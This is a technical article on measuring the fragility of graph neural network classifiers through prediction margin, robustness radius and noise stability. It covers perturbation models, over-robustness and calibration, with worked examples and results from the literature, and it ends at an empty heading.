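# Prediction margin, robustness radius and noise stability as measures of fragility in graph neural network classifiers

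## Graph neural network classifiers and three measures of a fragile prediction

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for graph data. Such data consists of a set of nodes, the edges that link them, and a list of numbers, called features, for each node. In a citation network, the nodes are papers, the edges are citations, and the features record which words appear in each paper. GNNs predict the properties of molecules, detect fraud and flag fake news. Many are classifiers, which assign each node, or each whole graph, to one of a fixed set of classes.

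An accurate classifier can still be fragile. One extra edge, or a small shift in one feature, may be enough to change its prediction for a particular node. Some of these changes are deliberate, as when fraudsters create fake connections to get past a credit-scoring system. Others occur without malice. Günnemann, in *Graph Neural Networks*, gives the example of gene interaction networks, which often contain spurious edges because of how biologists construct them. Anyone who relies on a GNN's prediction therefore needs to know how easily it would change. The prediction margin, the robustness radius and the noise stability are three measures of this. All three are based on the scores that the model computes, so this section first describes how it computes them.

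### From features to a class

Much of the research on fragile GNNs uses Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers in seven subject classes, with 5,429 citation links and 1,433 word features per paper. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, trained a model on it with only 20 labelled papers per class. Their graph convolutional network (GCN) remains a common target for robustness tests. It works in layers. Each layer replaces every node's feature vector with a weighted combination of that vector and the vectors of the node's neighbours, a step known as message passing. For the whole graph at once, the formula is

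$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right).$$

Row $v$ of the matrix $H^{(l)}$ holds the features of node $v$ after $l$ layers, and $H^{(0)}$ is the input $X$. The matrix $\tilde A$ has a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge, and 1s on its diagonal so that each node keeps a share of its own features. $\tilde D$ is a diagonal matrix of each node's number of neighbours plus one. $W^{(l)}$ contains the weights adjusted in training, and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function, usually one that sets negative numbers to zero.

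The same rule is easier to read for a single node. Write $N(v)$ for the neighbours of $v$, and $\tilde d_v$ for their number plus one. Then

$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\sum_{u \in N(v)\cup\{v\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_u \tilde d_v}}\; h_u^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right).$$

A neighbour with few edges of its own has a small $\tilde d_u$ and so counts for more in the sum.

Other GNNs combine the vectors differently. Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, describe a variant that takes the plain average of the vectors of a node and its neighbours, which differs from the GCN rule only in how it scales the terms. Their system, GraphSAGE, normally draws a random sample of neighbours to save computation. Two runs on an unchanged graph can then give different scores, which makes it harder to measure the effect of a change to the graph. *Meta-learning optimizes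 predictions of missing links in real-world networks* (2025) instead averages the vectors of the node and all its neighbours. Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025), in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, use a more general layer, with one weight matrix for the node's own vector and another for the sum, maximum or mean of its neighbours' vectors.

The last layer produces one number per class for each node. These numbers are the logits, and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. To turn logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities, the model applies the softmax function:

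$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}}.$$

Softmax keeps the order of the classes, so the class with the largest logit also has the largest probability. The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, $z_a - z_b = \ln(p_a/p_b)$, so it can be calculated from the probabilities alone. For example, a difference of 1.5 means that the leading class is about 4.5 times as probable as its rival.

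Everything so far concerns node classification, where each node gets its own logits. In graph classification, the model produces one set of logits for the whole graph, for instance to decide whether a circuit contains a hidden malicious component. It combines the final vectors of all the nodes, often by summing or averaging them, and computes the logits from the result. The three measures have the same form in both cases, but a change at any node can affect the logits of the whole graph, whereas a single node's logits depend on a limited region around it.

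### Why a change elsewhere can alter a node's class

In a graph neural network, the prediction for one node depends on other nodes, unlike in an image classifier that handles each picture separately. After one layer, the vector of $v$ contains its neighbours' features, and after two layers it also contains the features of their neighbours. A two-layer GCN's prediction for a node therefore depends on everything within two steps of it and nothing beyond.

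Changing a feature anywhere in this region can change the logits of $v$. Changing an edge can affect them in more ways. A new edge at $v$ adds a term to the sum and reduces the weight of the terms already there. With two layers, it also connects $v$ to the new neighbour's neighbours. Even with a single GCN layer, an edge that does not touch $v$ can affect its logits by changing the degree $\tilde d_u$ of a neighbour and hence that neighbour's weight. Günnemann reports that Nettack, a well-known attack (a deliberate search for a change that flips the prediction), tends to link its target to nodes of low degree, and suggests the degree scaling as a possible reason.

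*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) introduced Nettack and tested two kinds of attack. A direct attack makes changes at the target node itself, while an influencer attack makes changes only at other nodes, in this experiment five randomly chosen neighbours of the target. On a version of Cora, a GCN classified 90% of the target nodes correctly before any change, 67% after influencer attacks and 1% after direct attacks. The number of changes allowed was the target's degree plus two, which is enough to replace the whole neighbourhood of a paper with few citations. The direct-attack result is therefore weak evidence about small changes, but the influencer result shows that someone with no control over a node can still alter its predicted class.

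### Changes at test time and changes before training

Zügner and colleagues retrained the GCN on the altered graph before they recorded these percentages, so the percentages include the effect of the alterations on the weights the model learned. Changing the data before training is called poisoning, while changing the input to a model that is already trained is called evasion. The three measures discussed here belong to the evasion setting. They compare a trained model's output on a graph with its output on altered versions of that graph, with the weights held fixed.

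The distinction between attacking a trained model and poisoning its training data is less clear for graphs than for images. Kipf and Welling's model is an example of transductive learning: the nodes it must classify are already in the graph during training, but without their labels. Zügner and colleagues argue that attacking a model with fixed weights is unrealistic in this setting, since changing the graph also changes the training data. Günnemann regards poisoning as the more natural scenario for transductive learning but considers every combination worth studying. The inductive models of Hamilton and colleagues classify nodes that were absent during training, including nodes in entirely new graphs. Zügner and colleagues' objection has little force for these models, because applying a fixed model to a new graph is their ordinary use.

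Holding the weights fixed also separates the effect of graph changes on training from their effect on prediction. Günnemann describes an earlier experiment with Zügner in which changing 5% of the edges before training cut test accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 percentage points. Accuracy barely changed when they applied weights learned from the clean graph to the altered one, so the damage had come through training. A measurement that allows retraining mixes both effects and cannot show how fragile an existing model's predictions are.

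An attack can still flip a model's predictions when its weights are fixed, however. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on sets of 50 correctly classified nodes, allowing one edge change per node. On Cora, six optimised attacks flipped 26% to 32% of the GCN's predictions at test time and 29% to 33% when the model was retrained on the altered graph, so retraining made little difference with so small a change. Each set contained ten nodes with the highest degree, ten with the lowest degree, ten with the largest margin, ten with the smallest margin and ten chosen at random. The percentages apply to these selected nodes and don't measure how fragile the prediction at a particular node is. Ngo and colleagues also found that high-degree nodes are much harder to flip, and that the earlier practice of choosing targets without regard to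 degree makes GNNs look more fragile than they are.

### The three measures

Let $f_c(G)$ be the logit of class $c$ for the node of interest when the input is the graph $G$, which includes its features. Let $\hat c(G)$ be the class with the largest logit, and let $c^*$ be its value on the original graph. For graph classification, $f_c(G)$ is the logit for the whole graph, and the other definitions stay the same.

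The prediction margin is the logit of the predicted class minus the highest logit among the others:

$$m(G) = f_{c^*}(G) - \max_{c \neq c^*} f_c(G).$$

It shows how decided the model is on the input as it stands. A margin near zero means that two classes are almost tied. Computing it takes one run of the model and no assumption about what might change. (Ngo and colleagues start from the logit of the true class instead, so that their margin is negative for a misclassified node.)

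The robustness radius is the largest budget within which no allowed change alters the prediction:

$$r(G) = \sup\left\{\Delta \ge 0 : \hat c(G') = c^* \text{ for every allowed } G' \text{ with } d(G,G') \le \Delta \right\}.$$

Here $d(G,G')$ is the size of the change from $G$ to $G'$, for example the number of edges added or removed, and $\Delta$ takes whole-number values when the size is a count. The radius shows how small a change can be and still alter the prediction. The prediction must survive every change within a budget, so a single harmful change rules that budget out, however many harmless ones there are. This requirement also makes the radius hard to compute. Lu and colleagues, who define the radius of a GNN at a node in this way for edge changes, prove that deciding whether a prediction survives every change within a given budget is NP-complete, which means that no known method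 is fast in all cases.

Some papers define the radius as the size of the smallest change that flips the prediction. The two definitions give the same number for continuous features but differ by one for edges. If the smallest successful attack changes three edges, the radius is 2 as defined here and 3 under the other definition.

The noise stability is the probability that the prediction stays the same when the input changes at random:

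$$s(G) = \Pr\left[\hat c(\tau(G)) = c^*\right].$$

In this formula, $\tau(G)$ is a randomly altered copy of $G$. The alteration might delete each edge with a probability of 1%, or add a small random number to every feature. A noise stability of 0.98 means that two in every hundred altered copies receive a different class from $G$.

The same model can look fragile by its robustness radius and stable under random noise, because harmful changes may be rare among all possible changes. Günnemann observes that random changes often have a minor effect where specific ones have a dramatic effect. In the 2018 experiment, Zügner and colleagues also tried adding edges from the target to random nodes of other classes, with the same number of changes as the direct attack. 61% of the targets kept their correct class, compared with 1% under the direct attack. This comparison may understate the gap between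 the attack and neutral noise, since the random edges all led to nodes of the wrong class.

The three measures appear together in applied work, such as *Black-Box Robustness Probing of Graph Neural Networks for VLSI Circuit Netlists* (Karn, Knechtel and Sinanoglu, 2026), a study of circuit classifiers. None of them shows whether a prediction is correct, because a model can misclassify a node by a wide margin and keep the same wrong prediction under every small change.

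### A four-node example

A graph small enough to work out by hand makes the definitions concrete. Node $v$ has a single feature with the value 1. It has three neighbours, whose features are 1, 1 and −1.5. The model has one layer, which takes the plain average of $v$ and its neighbours:

$$h = \frac{1 + 1 + 1 - 1.5}{4} = 0.375.$$

The two classes, A and B, have logits $2h$ and $-2h$ respectively, with no further non-linear step. The logits here are 0.75 and −0.75, so the model predicts class A with a prediction margin of $0.75 - (-0.75) = 1.5$. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities of about 0.82 and 0.18.

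The third neighbour has a large effect on the margin. If its feature were 1, like the rest, the average would be 1 and the margin would be 4, with no change to $v$ itself. The choice of averaging rule has a smaller effect. Under Kipf and Welling's weights, the combined value would be about 0.427 instead of 0.375 if the three neighbours had no other edges. The plain average is more convenient because the neighbours' other edges don't affect it, so the prediction depends only on the four features and the three edges at $v$.

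The margin of 1.5 is fully defined. The radius and noise stability of the same prediction do not yet have values, because we have not specified whether features, edges or both may change, or how to measure the size of a change. Once we have, each of the three quantities can be measured by its own methods and checked against the other two.

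## Choosing which changes to the graph count

The robustness radius and noise stability of node $v$ in the four-node example depend on the perturbation model, which defines the features or edges that may change and how to measure the size of a change. The same prediction can have a large radius under one perturbation model and a radius of zero under another.

### Measuring the size of a change

For real-valued features, a common measure is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes:

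$$\lVert X' - X \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{u}\sum_{i}\left(x'_{u,i} - x_{u,i}\right)^2}.$$

Here $x_{u,i}$ and $x'_{u,i}$ are the values of feature $i$ of node $u$ before and after the change. Edges and binary features, such as whether a word appears in a paper, can only be present or absent, and changes to them are usually measured by the L0 count, the number of entries that differ. An undirected edge fills two entries of the adjacency matrix, so a report should state whether such an edge is counted once or twice.

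In the example, node $v$ stays in class A as long as the sum of the four features, currently 1.5, is positive. The table gives the radius under five perturbation models. The last row assumes that the wider graph contains a node with feature −2.

| What may change | Measure | Smallest change that flips the prediction | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v$'s own feature | L2 | lower it by 1.5 | 1.5 |
| The three neighbours' features | L2 | lower each by 0.5 | 0.87 |
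| All four features | L2 | lower each by 0.375 | 0.75 |
| Edges at $v$, deletion only | L0 | delete both links to neighbours with feature 1 | 1 |
| Edges at $v$, deletion and insertion | L0 | add a link to the node with feature −2 | 0 |

Noise stability also depends on which changes count. It is 0.9999 if each of the three edges has a 1% chance of disappearing, and about 0.93 if we add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every feature.

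If the measure stays the same, allowing more kinds of change can lower the radius but can't raise it. The radius for changes to the target's own features is therefore an upper limit on the radius for changes to the whole neighbourhood. An L2 radius of 0.75 and an L0 radius of 1 can't be compared this way because they are in different units.

The units of the features also affect the radius. Suppose the feature in the example is height above sea level in metres, and someone converts it to centimetres. The four values become 100, 100, 100 and −150. If the model's weights shrink by a factor of 100 to compensate, every logit and the margin stay the same, but the L2 radius for all four features rises from 0.75 to 75, even though the model is no less fragile. When nodes have several features and only one of them changes units, the effect is harder to undo. Changes to that feature then count 100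 times as much relative to the others as they did before, so the smallest harmful change may involve different features.

An L2 radius therefore needs a statement of how the features were scaled. One convention is to divide each feature by its standard deviation. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) uses a more flexible option, setting separate lower and upper limits for every feature at every node. A feature that cannot change in reality gets a range of zero width. These limits only show whether a prediction stays the same under one particular set of allowed changes, so obtaining a radius requires widening all the ranges by the same factor.

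### Features or edges, and at which nodes

Which changes count should depend on the application. Günnemann points out that altering a node's features may be fairly easy in settings where adding an edge is hard. For example, the owner of a social media account can rewrite its profile in minutes but cannot make well-known accounts follow it. Edge changes should count in other applications, such as a citation network with missing references.

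Allowing only the target's own features to change is appropriate when the question is about one faulty record. If every record may contain errors, the features of the whole neighbourhood should be allowed to change, since small errors at many nodes can add up, as they do in the third row of the table. Günnemann also argues that a real attacker probably controls a few nodes and may have no access to the target, which supports a test in which everything except the target may change.

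Features and edges can also change together, but there is no natural way to equate a shift in a feature with a number of changed edges. Liu and colleagues' method allows both kinds of change and keeps a separate budget for each. Defining a single radius then requires varying one budget while holding the rest fixed.

### Deletion only, or insertion too

There are far fewer edges to delete than to add. The citation graph Cora has about 5,400 edges but more than 3.6 million unconnected pairs of papers. In *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019) proved many more predictions safe when an attacker could only remove edges than when the attacker could also add them. They used a GNN that spreads class scores through the graph by PageRank, which weights nodes by how often a random walk visits them.

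Counting only deletions is right when the concern is spurious edges, as in the gene interaction networks that Günnemann describes, because deleting edges can then produce the correct graph. If the concern is fake connections made by fraudsters, insertions need to be counted. Some studies consider only deletions for a more practical reason. Liu and colleagues note that earlier exact methods implemented only deletion to keep the computation manageable. A large deletion-only radius is little evidence of robustness to new edges. The radius may be infinite, if no combination of deletions flips the prediction.

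### Budgets for one node and for the whole graph

Lu and colleagues put the choices about edges into a single definition. Take a graph with nodes $V$, edges $E$ and features $X$. The user picks a set $F$ of fragile edges, which are the node pairs whose edge may appear or disappear. The admissible set contains every graph with the same nodes and features whose edges $E'$ satisfy three conditions:

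$$E \setminus F \subseteq E' \subseteq E \cup F,$$

$$|E \setminus E'| + |E' \setminus E| \le \Delta,$$

$$|N_G(u) \setminus N_{G'}(u)| + |N_{G'}(u) \setminus N_G(u)| \le \delta \quad \text{for every node } u.$$

The first condition leaves everything outside $F$ unchanged. If $F = E$, edges can only be deleted, but if $F$ contains all pairs of distinct nodes, edges can also be inserted. The global budget $\Delta$ is the total number of edges that may change in the graph, and the local budget $\delta$ limits the changes at each node. Lu and colleagues use directed graphs, so $N_G(u)$ contains the nodes with an edge into $u$. They drop the local budget when they compute the robustness radius. The idea of fragile edges comes from Bojchevski and Günnemann, who apply it to edges that an attacker controls and to edges whose existence is uncertain.

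A global budget alone suits a question about one node, but it is very permissive when the question is how many predictions a single altered graph can flip. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Cora-ML, a citation network related to Cora, where it puts a budget of 5% of the edges at 798 changes. The average paper in Cora-ML has 5.68 links, and most have fewer than three. The figure of 798 appears to count each edge twice, since Bojchevski and Günnemann list 8,416 edges for Cora-ML, and 5% of that is about 420. Either budget is enough to replace the entire neighbourhoods of many papers.

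Gosch, Geisler and colleagues therefore added a local limit, which caps the number of edge changes at each node at half its degree. With a global budget of 25% of the edges belonging to the nodes under attack, the accuracy of a GCN on Cora-ML fell from 82.5% to 38.0% without the local limit and to 48.5% with it. Part of this gap may arise because they used a different attack in each case. They also trained a model on a small social network to withstand changes with no local limit. It learned to almost ignore the edges, which made it very robust to edge changes but of little use as a graph model.

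Local budgets alone have the opposite weakness, because they allow changes at every node at once. Bojchevski and Günnemann found that adding a global budget to their local ones considerably increased the number of predictions they could prove safe.

### Fixed budgets and budgets scaled to degree

Changing three edges barely alters the citations of a paper with 100 but can replace all the citations of a paper with three. A fixed budget of edge changes therefore makes nodes with few edges look fragile, which partly explains why Ngo and colleagues found high-degree nodes much harder to flip. Fixed budgets still make sense when every edge costs an attacker the same amount, for example when fake followers are sold at a set price per account.

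A budget scaled to degree asks instead what share of a node's neighbourhood must change. Half the degree is one version. Bojchevski and Günnemann use

$$b_v = \max(d_v - 11 + s,\, 0),$$

where $d_v$ is the degree of node $v$ and $s$ sets the strength of the attack. They justify this by the greater robustness of high-degree nodes. At $s = 10$, a node may change all but one of as many edges as it has. At $s = 5$, a node with 20 edges may change 14, while a node with six or fewer may change none. Only changes elsewhere in the graph can then flip the prediction for such a node, so a high share of robust nodes at small $s$ may owe much to low-degree nodes with no budget of their own. Results under a scaled budget are easier to judge when a report lists them by degree.

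### Whether a change leaves the true class intact

All of these budgets rest on the assumption that a small change leaves the correct label unchanged. A person can check this for an image by looking at the altered version, but nobody can do so reliably for a large graph. Counting the changed edges is a poor substitute for this check when most nodes have only a few edges.

*Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) tested the assumption on synthetic graphs for which the right answer can be calculated. The generator, a contextual stochastic block model, assigns each of 1,000 nodes to one of two classes at random. It draws each node's features from a normal distribution centred on its class average, then links two nodes with a probability of 0.63% if they share a class and 0.15% if they don't. The average node has about three neighbours of its own class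 and fewer than one of the other, similar to Cora. A parameter $K$ sets the distance between the two class averages, in standard deviations. At $K = 1$, the features alone identify the class 68.4% of the time, and features and edges together 91.7%. At $K = 5$, the features alone achieve 99.3%, so the edges hardly matter.

Because the probabilities are known, Gosch and colleagues could compute the most likely class of any node in any altered graph. This calculation is called the Bayes classifier, and no other method can be more accurate on average. They treated its answer as the true class. They then linked each test node to a number of nodes from the other class and recorded how often the true class changed:

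| Edge changes at the node | $K = 1$ | $K = 2$ | $K = 3$ | $K = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 25.7% | 14.1% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 28.8% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| Node's degree | 55.4% | 39.6% | 21.9% | 3.2% |
| Degree plus two | 99.4% | 80.5% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

The last row is the budget that Zügner and colleagues used in the 2018 Nettack experiment. If Cora resembles these graphs at low $K$, many of the changed predictions in that experiment may have been reasonable, because the node's altered neighbourhood fit another class better. Smaller budgets reduce this problem but don't remove it. Half the degree is about two edges for a typical node here, and at $K = 1$ altering two edges changed the true class of a quarter of the nodes.

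### Over-robustness

Gosch and colleagues call a classifier over-robust at a node if it starts with the correct class and keeps it after a change that has altered the true class. To measure this, they count how many edge changes each prediction survives, divide by the node's degree, and average over the test nodes to get $R$. They repeat the calculation but stop counting once the true class changes, which gives a smaller number $R_{\text{true}}$. The over-robust share is

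$$R^{\text{over}} = 1 - \frac{R_{\text{true}}}{R}.$$

For a GCN at $K = 0.5$, with the node's degree as the budget, 30.3% of the robustness measured under a deliberately weak attack was over-robustness. The attack linked each target to the nodes of the other class whose features were most similar to its own. Under Nettack, the share was 11.4%. Combining the GCN with label propagation, which spreads the known classes of training nodes along the edges, reduced the share under the weak attack to 20.9% with no loss of accuracy.

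The choice of attack also affects comparisons between models. Under a strong attack, ranking models by ordinary robustness gave the same order as a ranking that took the true class into account. Weak attacks could change the order significantly.

Evidence from real graphs is less direct, because no one can compute the true class there. On Cora-ML, Gosch and colleagues added edges from a target paper to papers of one other class until a GCN changed its prediction. For papers with a single link, the median prediction stayed the same after more than ten added edges. Gosch and colleagues suspect that the most stable quarter of predictions are over-robust. However, the number of added edges is an upper limit on the radius, because the edges again came from a version of the weak attack, and a better choice might have changed the predictions with fewer edges.

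Jo, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, object that this analysis works only on synthetic graphs and is hard to extend to real ones. A common alternative accepts a change if statistics such as the degree distribution stay similar. On Cora, they found that an attacker who chose edges to evade four such tests could increase the number of edges by more than 10% before any of them detected a significant difference. They propose training a model to score how suspicious each edge looks. This is a better test of whether a defender would notice a change, but an inconspicuous edge can still alter the true class.

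Much recent work still relies on counting edits. *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) requires an altered graph to stay close in meaning to the original, but typically enforces this with a budget for edited edges or features. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, defines an attack as a search among all graphs within a budget, with no condition on the true class.

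### When a larger radius is better

A larger radius is an improvement as long as every change within it leaves the correct answer the same. Beyond that point, more robustness means the model fails to use evidence. The extreme case is a classifier that uses only a node's own features. Its radius for edge changes is infinite, yet at $K = 1$ it would be wrong for almost a third of the nodes in the synthetic graphs.

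Whether an alteration changes the correct class depends on how it came about. A fraudster who buys fake connections is still a fraudster, so a model should keep its original prediction even if the altered graph looks like that of an honest customer. But if a criminal takes over an honest customer's account and links it to fraudulent ones, the correct class has changed, and a model with a large robustness radius will miss the change. The two altered graphs can look the same, and in that case no classifier that is given only the graph can be right about both.

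When the changes are known to be errors or deception, a larger radius is better at equal accuracy. When they may reflect real events, it is useful to compare the radius with the node's degree. In the synthetic graphs where edges mattered, the average number of edge changes needed to change a node's true class was no greater than its degree. A model whose edge radius is several times the degree may not be using the graph, which can be checked, for example, by comparing its accuracy with that of a model trained on the features alone.

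## Measuring the prediction margin

The prediction margin can be measured without a perturbation model, unlike the robustness radius and noise stability. Margins are hard to compare, however, because the term refers to different quantities in different papers, and because rescaling a model's weights can change the margin without changing any prediction.

### Predicted class or true class

The predicted-class margin defined earlier is never negative and requires no label, so it suits a model in use, where nobody knows the correct classes. Most research on attacks starts from the true class $y$ instead:

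$$m_{\text{true}}(G) = f_y(G) - \max_{c \neq y} f_c(G).$$

The two margins are equal when the model classifies the node correctly. When it doesn't, the true-class margin is negative and can also differ in size from the predicted-class margin. Suppose three classes have logits of 3, 2.5 and 1, and the third class is correct. The predicted-class margin is 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, and the true-class margin is 1 − 3 = −2.

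The true-class margin is convenient for testing accuracy under attack because its sign shows whether the model is wrong. The predicted-class margin is better to use with the robustness radius and noise stability, which measure whether a prediction changes, regardless of whether it was correct. Averaging true-class margins over all nodes combines the effects of fragility and misclassification, but averaging over only the correctly classified nodes avoids this.

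### Uses of the margin in graph research

In the 2018 Nettack paper, Zügner and colleagues reported a "classification margin" for every target, calculated from the true class and softmax probabilities. The attack maximised a difference of log-probabilities, which equals a difference of logits, so the paper used both probability and logit scales. In each of five runs, they attacked the ten correctly classified nodes with the largest margins, the ten with the smallest, and 20 more chosen at random. *Topological Effects on Attacks Against Vertex Classification* (2020) used the same selection method and measured attacks by how far they reduced the margin.

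Later work used margins to steer attacks that share one budget among many nodes. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, found that attacks which maximise cross-entropy, the usual training loss, spend much of their budget on nodes that the model already misclassifies. One of their replacements maximises

$$\tanh\left(\max_{c \neq y} f_c - f_y\right),$$

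which changes fastest when the margin is near zero and so directs the attack towards nearly tied nodes. Han, Lai and colleagues (2023), in *Cost Aware Untargeted Poisoning Attack Against Graph Neural Networks*, multiplied each node's loss by a weight that shrinks with the square of its margin. Changing 5% of Cora's edges before training cut a GCN's accuracy from 84.6% to 76.6% with the ordinary loss and to 67.0% with these weights. Both methods rely on the idea that small margins go with small radii, which needs evidence of its own.

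*Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same term for the probability of the true class after an attack minus its probability before. If an attack lowers that probability from 0.9 to 0.6, this margin is −0.3, although the model still classifies the node correctly. Under the 2018 definition, a negative margin means that the node is misclassified. The logit version has become standard in learning theory, for example in *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (Liang, Yi and colleagues, 2026).

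| Source | What the margin compares | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Zügner and colleagues | true class and best other class | probabilities in the results, log-probabilities in the attack |
| Geisler and colleagues | true class and best other class | probabilities in the analysis, logits in the attack |
| Han and colleagues | true class and best other class | logits |
| Fang and colleagues | true class after and before an attack | probabilities |
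| Liang and colleagues | true class and best other class | logits |

### The scale problem

In the four-node example, where the logits are $2h$ and $-2h$, the margin is 1.5 and the gap between the two class probabilities is 0.635. Multiplying the model's weights by ten changes the logits to $20h$ and $-20h$, which raises the margin to 15 and the probability gap to 0.9999994.

The sign of $h$ still decides the class, so the new model makes the same prediction as the old one on every input. Its robustness radius and noise stability are therefore the same under every perturbation model, and a model with a margin of 15 may be just as fragile as one with a margin of 1.5.

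Temperature scaling has the same effect. This common method of correcting a model's confidence after training divides every logit by a positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax step. In the example it gives:

| Temperature $T$ | Logit margin | Probability of class A | Probability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.679 | 0.358 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.635 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.953 | 0.905 |
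| 0.1 | 15 | 0.9999997 | 0.9999994 |

Computing the margin from probabilities keeps it between −1 and 1, but it still depends on the scale of the logits. With two classes, the probability margin is $\tanh(m/2)$, where $m$ is the logit margin. It also saturates, so logit margins of 15 and 20 both give a probability margin of 1.0000 to four decimal places.

Logit margins are safer than probability gaps for ranking nodes within one model. Changing the temperature scales every logit margin by the same factor, which preserves their order, but it can reverse a ranking by probability gap. For example, consider a model with seven classes, as in Cora. At node X, the top two logits are 1.2 apart and the other five classes have almost no probability. At node Y, the top logit is 1.5 above the other six, which are tied, so Y has the larger logit margin at any temperature. At a temperature of 1, the probability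 gap is 0.54 at X and 0.33 at Y, which ranks X first. At a temperature of 0.2, the gaps are 0.9951 and 0.9961, which ranks Y first.

Some calibration methods change even the ranking of nodes by logit margin. *Be Confident! Towards Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks via Confidence Calibration* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) trains a second GCN that uses the logits of the first to set a separate temperature for each node. All the temperatures are positive, so the predicted classes stay the same. But a node with a margin of 3 and a temperature of 2 has a margin of 1.5 after calibration, which ranks it below a node with a margin of 2 and a temperature of 1. A report of margins should therefore state whether they were measured before or after calibration.

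### How confident GNNs are

A model's confidence in a prediction is the probability it assigns to the predicted class. If the confidence is $p$, the probability gap is at least $2p - 1$, since the runner-up's probability is at most $1 - p$. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 80% of the predictions it makes with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. If more than 80% of them are correct, the model is underconfident.

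The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the $N$ test predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, then compares the accuracy in each bin with the average confidence there:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{|B_i|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_i) - \text{conf}(B_i)\bigr|.$$

The bins are an approximation. *WATS* (2025), a paper on a calibration method, explains that a limited sample does not allow an exact calculation. The ECE also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a model is underconfident or overconfident.

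Wang and colleagues tested the GCN and the graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, on four citation networks. Plots of accuracy against confidence showed that both were underconfident in most bins, whereas other modern neural networks tend to be overconfident. These are the ECEs with 20 labelled nodes per class and 20 bins, before and after scaling with a single temperature:

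| Dataset | GCN | GCN, scaled | GAT | GAT, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 13.5% | 4.9% | 15.6% | 7.2% |
| Citeseer | 12.5% | 6.4% | 15.3% | 9.2% |
| Pubmed | 5.9% | 5.4% | 8.4% | 6.6% |
| CoraFull | 19.9% | 10.1% | 21.2% | 11.0% |

When the number of training labels increased to 60 per class, the GCN's error fell to 9.4% on Cora but rose to 23.4% on CoraFull.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Under-Confidence in GNNs from the Final Layer*, cite several earlier papers for the same tendency, including the 2022 work that introduced GATS, another calibration method. Their own uncalibrated results for the GCN and GAT match the 2021 ones to the last digit, so they are probably not new measurements, but their results for other models are new. GraphSAGE had an ECE of 9.9% on Cora. GCNII, a much deeper network, had an ECE of 35.5% on Cora and 35.3% on Citeseer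 but only 5.7% on Pubmed. On Chameleon and Squirrel, two graphs whose edges often join nodes of different classes, the calibration errors of three models ranged from 10.4% to 18.1%.

Huang and colleagues trace part of the underconfidence to weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. The difference between two logits is $h \cdot (w_a - w_b)$, where $h$ is the node's vector before the last layer and $w_a$ and $w_b$ are that layer's weights for the two classes. A stronger penalty keeps the weight vectors closer together, which tends to shrink the margins. Huang and colleagues prove that weight decay in the last layer acts like a temperature above 1 at each training step. Reducing this weight decay, and then moving each node's vector towards the weights of its predicted class, cut the GCN's calibration error on Cora from 13.5% to 3.4%. The margins of two trained GNNs may therefore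 differ because of a training setting that has little to do with how easily their predictions flip.

### Calibration and changed graphs

If a classifier is calibrated, its margin can be converted into the odds that a prediction is correct. With two classes, a margin of 1.5 means odds of about 4.5 to 1. These odds are an average over nodes from the same source as the test data. They don't apply to a graph that someone has altered, because good calibration on clean data doesn't show how a model behaves on altered data.

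Two small models illustrate this. Suppose each node has one feature $x$, equal to 1 or −1. Class A contains 80% of the nodes with $x = 1$, and class B contains 80% of those with $x = -1$. The first model sets the logit of A minus the logit of B to $1.386x$. Its confidence is then 0.8 for every node, and it is right 80% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. Its prediction for a node with $x = 1$ flips only when $x$ falls below 0.

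The second model first replaces $x$ with a value that is 1 at $x = 1$, falls in a straight line to −1 at $x = 0.98$, and stays at −1 for anything lower. It gives the same output as the first model for every node in the data, so its margins and calibration are identical, and no test on clean data can distinguish the two models. However, its prediction for a node with $x = 1$ flips as soon as $x$ falls below 0.99.

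Attacks can make a classifier's confidence very inaccurate. *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (2019) reports the true-class margins of selected Cora-ML nodes before and after a Nettack attack. For an undefended GCN, the average margin fell from 0.693 to −0.839, and accuracy on these nodes after the attack was 2.5%. If the margins are differences of probabilities, as their range suggests, the average confidence after the attack was at least 0.839. The ECE on these nodes would then be at least 81%, far above any of the clean-data errors, with the model now overconfident.

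### Summarising margins over a test set

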